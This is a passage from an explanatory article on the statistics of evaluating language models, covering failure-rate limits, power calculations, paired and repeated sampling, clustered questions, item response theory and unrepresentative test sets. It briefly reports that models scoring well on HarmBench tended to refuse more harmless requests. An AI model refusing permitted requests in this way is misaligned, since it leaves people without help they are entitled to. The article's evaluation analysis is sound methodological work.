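Suppose the nurse reads 20 answers and finds nothing dangerous. If the true failure rate were f, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − f)²⁰. That chance is 5% when f is about 14%, so the test can't rule out a rate nearly that high. The *rule of three* approximates this limit as 3/n, where n is the number of answers, which gives 15% here. To lower the limit to 1%, the nurse would have to read 300 answers without finding a failure.

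The rule also applies when a test records no successes. No model met Epoch AI's standard on any of the 11 tasks, but even if those tasks were a random sample of the work, a model could still do up to 24% of that work.

Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that finding no cases doesn't show that a treatment is harmless, and recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked. The same question applies to an LLM judge. If the judge catches only half of all dangerous answers and reports none among 20, the true rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as about 28%.

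Even a low limit on the failure rate can leave many failures once a model is in use. If a million people ask for advice, a 1% failure rate means 10,000 bad answers. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) gives the difference in scale between testing and use as one reason tests before release miss failures that appear afterwards. It measures how likely each test question is to produce a bad answer, then uses those probabilities to forecast the worst cases among a much larger number of questions.

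Asking each question once can also hide a failure. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that models sometimes failed on prompts they usually handled safely, even with randomness set to its lowest level. If a question produces a dangerous answer 5% of the time, a single attempt will miss the problem 19 times out of 20.

### Telling two models apart

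A comparison has two margins of error, one for each model. Before running it, researchers can calculate its *power*, the chance that it will detect a real difference of a given size. They usually aim for 80% power, with a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists. If each model gets its own questions, the number needed per model is roughly:

> 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

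The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 and 0.84 come from the two chances chosen above. For two models with true rates of 60% and 65%, the formula gives about 1,470 questions per model. Halving the difference multiplies the number of questions by four. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) calculated in advance that it needed 796 observations per condition to tell 50% from 57%.

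The table shows what different numbers of independent questions can do:

| Questions per model | Margin around a score of 60% | Failure rate still possible after no failures | Difference detectable near 60%, with separate questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±21 points | 15% | 43 points |
| 30 | ±18 points | 10% | 35 points |
| 92 | ±10 points | 3.3% | 20 points |
| 400 | ±4.8 points | 0.75% | 10 points |
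| 1,500 | ±2.5 points | 0.2% | 5 points |

With 30 questions, the company can find out that one model is far worse than another, but it probably can't rank two good ones.

### Getting more out of each question

The simplest improvement is to give both models the same questions and analyze the difference on each one. A question that both models pass, or both fail, then adds nothing to the difference, so it no longer matters whether the set happens to contain many hard questions. Suppose two models perform like this:

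| | Model Y passes | Model Y fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Model X passes** | 52% | 13% |
| **Model X fails** | 8% | 27% |

Model X passes 65% of the questions and model Y passes 60%, but their results differ on only 21%. Detecting the 5-point difference takes about 650 questions if both models answer the same ones, compared with 1,470 per model if they answer different ones. This reduction depends on the same questions being hard for both models, which Miller expects even when the models are unrelated.

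Detailed scores can also reduce the number of questions needed. A pass/fail verdict treats an answer that just misses the standard the same as a useless one. At a pass rate of 60%, such verdicts have a standard deviation of 0.49. If rubric scores between 0 and 1 had a standard deviation of 0.25, about a quarter as many questions would give the same margin of error. This helps only if the finer scores reflect real differences in quality. A 5-point difference in rubric scores also doesn't mean the same as a 5-point difference in pass rate.

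Miller combines both methods in an example where scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5. Detecting a 3-point difference in this example takes about 730 questions. Miller gives 969 because the paper's calculation reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) by only a third, while pairing at this correlation halves it. With pass/fail verdicts near 60% and different questions for each model, each would need about 4,200 questions.

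The company could also ask each question several times and average the scores. This reduces the noise from a model answering the same question differently each time, but not the noise from the choice of questions. In another of Miller's examples, with pass/fail scores and questions of evenly varied difficulty, two answers per question cut the variance of a model's score by a third, and four cut it by half. More repetitions can't cut the variance by more than two thirds here, so the margin of error never falls below about 58% of its original width. Asking the same 30 questions a thousand times would measure a model's performance on those 30 almost exactly, but would still leave uncertainty about how it would do on others.

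Repetition works much better in combination with pairing. Wang calculated the difference that two typical models would have to show on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, to be statistically significant:

| Method | Difference needed |
|---|---|
| Separate questions, one answer each | 11 points |
| Separate questions, averaged answers | 8 points |
| Same questions, one answer each | 8 points |
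| Same questions, averaged answers | 2 to 4 points |

Pairing removes much of the noise from the choice of questions. Most of the remaining noise comes from variation in the models' answers, which averaging reduces. These figures are lower than power calculations would give, because a test detects a true difference of exactly this size only about half the time. All of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, so the gains may differ for advice or essays.

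Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, is not a good substitute for averaging. Miller shows that a model that passes one question 60% of the time and another 40% of the time can, at a lower temperature, always pass the first and always fail the second. The answers to each question stop varying, but the scores differ more from question to question. The company would also be testing the model at a setting its users may never encounter.

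None of these methods removes a judge's errors, which need the separate corrections based on human labels. Messing (2026) found in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that intervals that ignore the choice of judge and prompt contain the true value less often as the number of questions grows. More questions narrow the interval but don't reduce the judge's error.

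### Related questions count for less

All the numbers so far assume that the questions are independent. But a model that misunderstands one version of the driving question will probably misunderstand the next version too, so the second result adds little. Survey statisticians estimate how many independent questions a set is worth with this formula:

> number of questions / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of questions in each related group, and ρ measures how similar the results are within a group. ρ is 0 if they are no more alike than results from different groups, and 1 if they are identical. If the company writes six versions of each of five family problems and ρ is 0.5, its 30 questions provide as much information as 30/3.5, or about nine, independent questions.

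The loss can be large. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. When Miller accounted for questions sharing a passage, the standard error of an Anthropic model's score roughly tripled, so the test was about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. On RACE-H, another reading test, which has only three or four questions per passage, the standard error grew by just 10%.

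Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, repeatedly drew sets of 100 mathematics problems. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the set contained ten variants of each of ten templates. In the second case, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time. Software tasks from the same project were much less alike than variants of the same template, so 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 random ones.

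Qiu also shows that a test's own results can't always reveal this problem. If every question is about driving, the answers don't show how much worse the model might be at advising on a move into a care home. Earlier results on a wider range of questions can supply an estimate.

If the company uses several wordings of each question, it should keep them together in the analysis. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this by *resampling*, which means repeatedly drawing questions at random from the test, with repeats allowed, to see how much the result varies. Each draw takes a question with all its paraphrases. In TASTE, the same proposals appeared in several pairs, so the true margin of error around 60% is probably wider than 10 points.

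### Choosing the most informative questions

A question that every model passes can't help to rank them. *Item response theory*, which test designers developed for human exams, gives each question a difficulty and each test-taker an ability on the same scale. The chance of success is then:

> logistic(discrimination × (ability − difficulty))

The logistic function is the same one as in AlpacaEval's length correction. If ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. *Discrimination* is how sharply the chance rises as ability passes that point. The information a question gives about a model's ability is discrimination² × P × (1 − P), where P is the chance of success. For a model with an ability of 1:

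| Question | Difficulty | Discrimination | Chance of success | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −2 | 1 | 95% | 0.045 |
| Well matched | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Well matched and sharp | 1 | 2 | 50% | 1.00 |

One question of the last kind gives about as much information as 22 of the easy ones. In an *adaptive test*, a program estimates the model's ability from its answers so far, asks the remaining question that would be most informative, and updates the estimate.

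*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, August 2026) applied this method to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 prompts and 192 models. For three of the benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen prompts, 97% to 99% fewer than the full benchmark contains, estimated a model's full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random prompts. They also closely reproduced the full benchmarks' rankings of the models, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reported that short tests needed at least 80% fewer prompts on every benchmark where they could reproduce the ranking closely.

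Choosing prompts carefully helps less as a test gets longer. With 50 prompts, random selection estimated the score at least as well as careful selection on five of the eight benchmarks. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) found the same pattern on tests of ability, where adaptive selection greatly improved rankings based on ten questions but barely changed those based on 500.

Someone also has to run the full test first. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed nearly a million answers to estimate how hard each prompt was and how well it separated stronger models from weaker ones. A company with 30 new questions and three models has no comparable data. Wang adds that when models' answers vary a lot from one attempt to the next, a few questions can't give a reliable signal, however carefully they are chosen.

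Selected questions can also mislead when a new model is much better than the old ones. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, used 10% of the questions in seven benchmarks to predict models' full scores. They chose questions using results from a range of models, then repeated the experiment using only the weaker half of the models and tested the predictions on the top 30%:

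| How they chose the questions | Error for similar models | Error for stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Their own selection method | 1.9 | 11.4 |
| A method based on item response theory | 2.4 | 4.3 |
| At random | 3.5 | 3.8 |

The question-selection method was the best for similar models but far worse than random selection for stronger ones. A developer who wants to track small changes during training can reasonably use selected questions, but a random sample is safer for a model that may be much stronger than its predecessors.

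Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that a short test shows only that fewer prompts can reproduce a benchmark's results, not that the benchmark predicts how safely a model will behave in real use. HarmBench, for example, rewards refusing harmful requests, and models that did well on it tended to refuse more harmless requests too. A model that refused everything would get full marks on a ten-prompt version, just as it would on the full benchmark.

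### Questions that don't represent what people ask

A confidence interval applies only to the population of questions that the sample came from. If the company's employees write the questions, the interval applies to the questions such employees tend to write, which may differ from what families ask.

Suppose 70% of families send something short like "dad wont stop driving help", and the rest describe their situation in detail. A model gives good advice on half the short messages and 85% of the detailed ones, so its true success rate is 60.5%. But the company's employees write carefully, and only 10% of their test questions are short. With 10,000 questions, the model would score about 81.5%, which is 21 points too high even though the margin of error is less than one point.

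Qiu found a milder case in the software tasks. Choosing projects evenly, regardless of how many tasks each contributed to the benchmark, lowered the average score by 3 to 4 points. Reweighting the results by difficulty removed most of the error. If the company knew how common the short messages were, it could likewise give them 70% of the weight. But a set of 30 questions would include only three short ones, so most of the score would depend on those three answers and the margin would grow to roughly 40 points. Reweighting also can't help with a kind of question missing from the set.

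The company would do better to draw the 30 questions at random from messages families have already sent. About 21 would then be short, without anyone having to know the right proportion. A new service has no such messages, however. People may also ask different things once they learn what the chatbot does well, so the company would need to draw a new sample from time to time.
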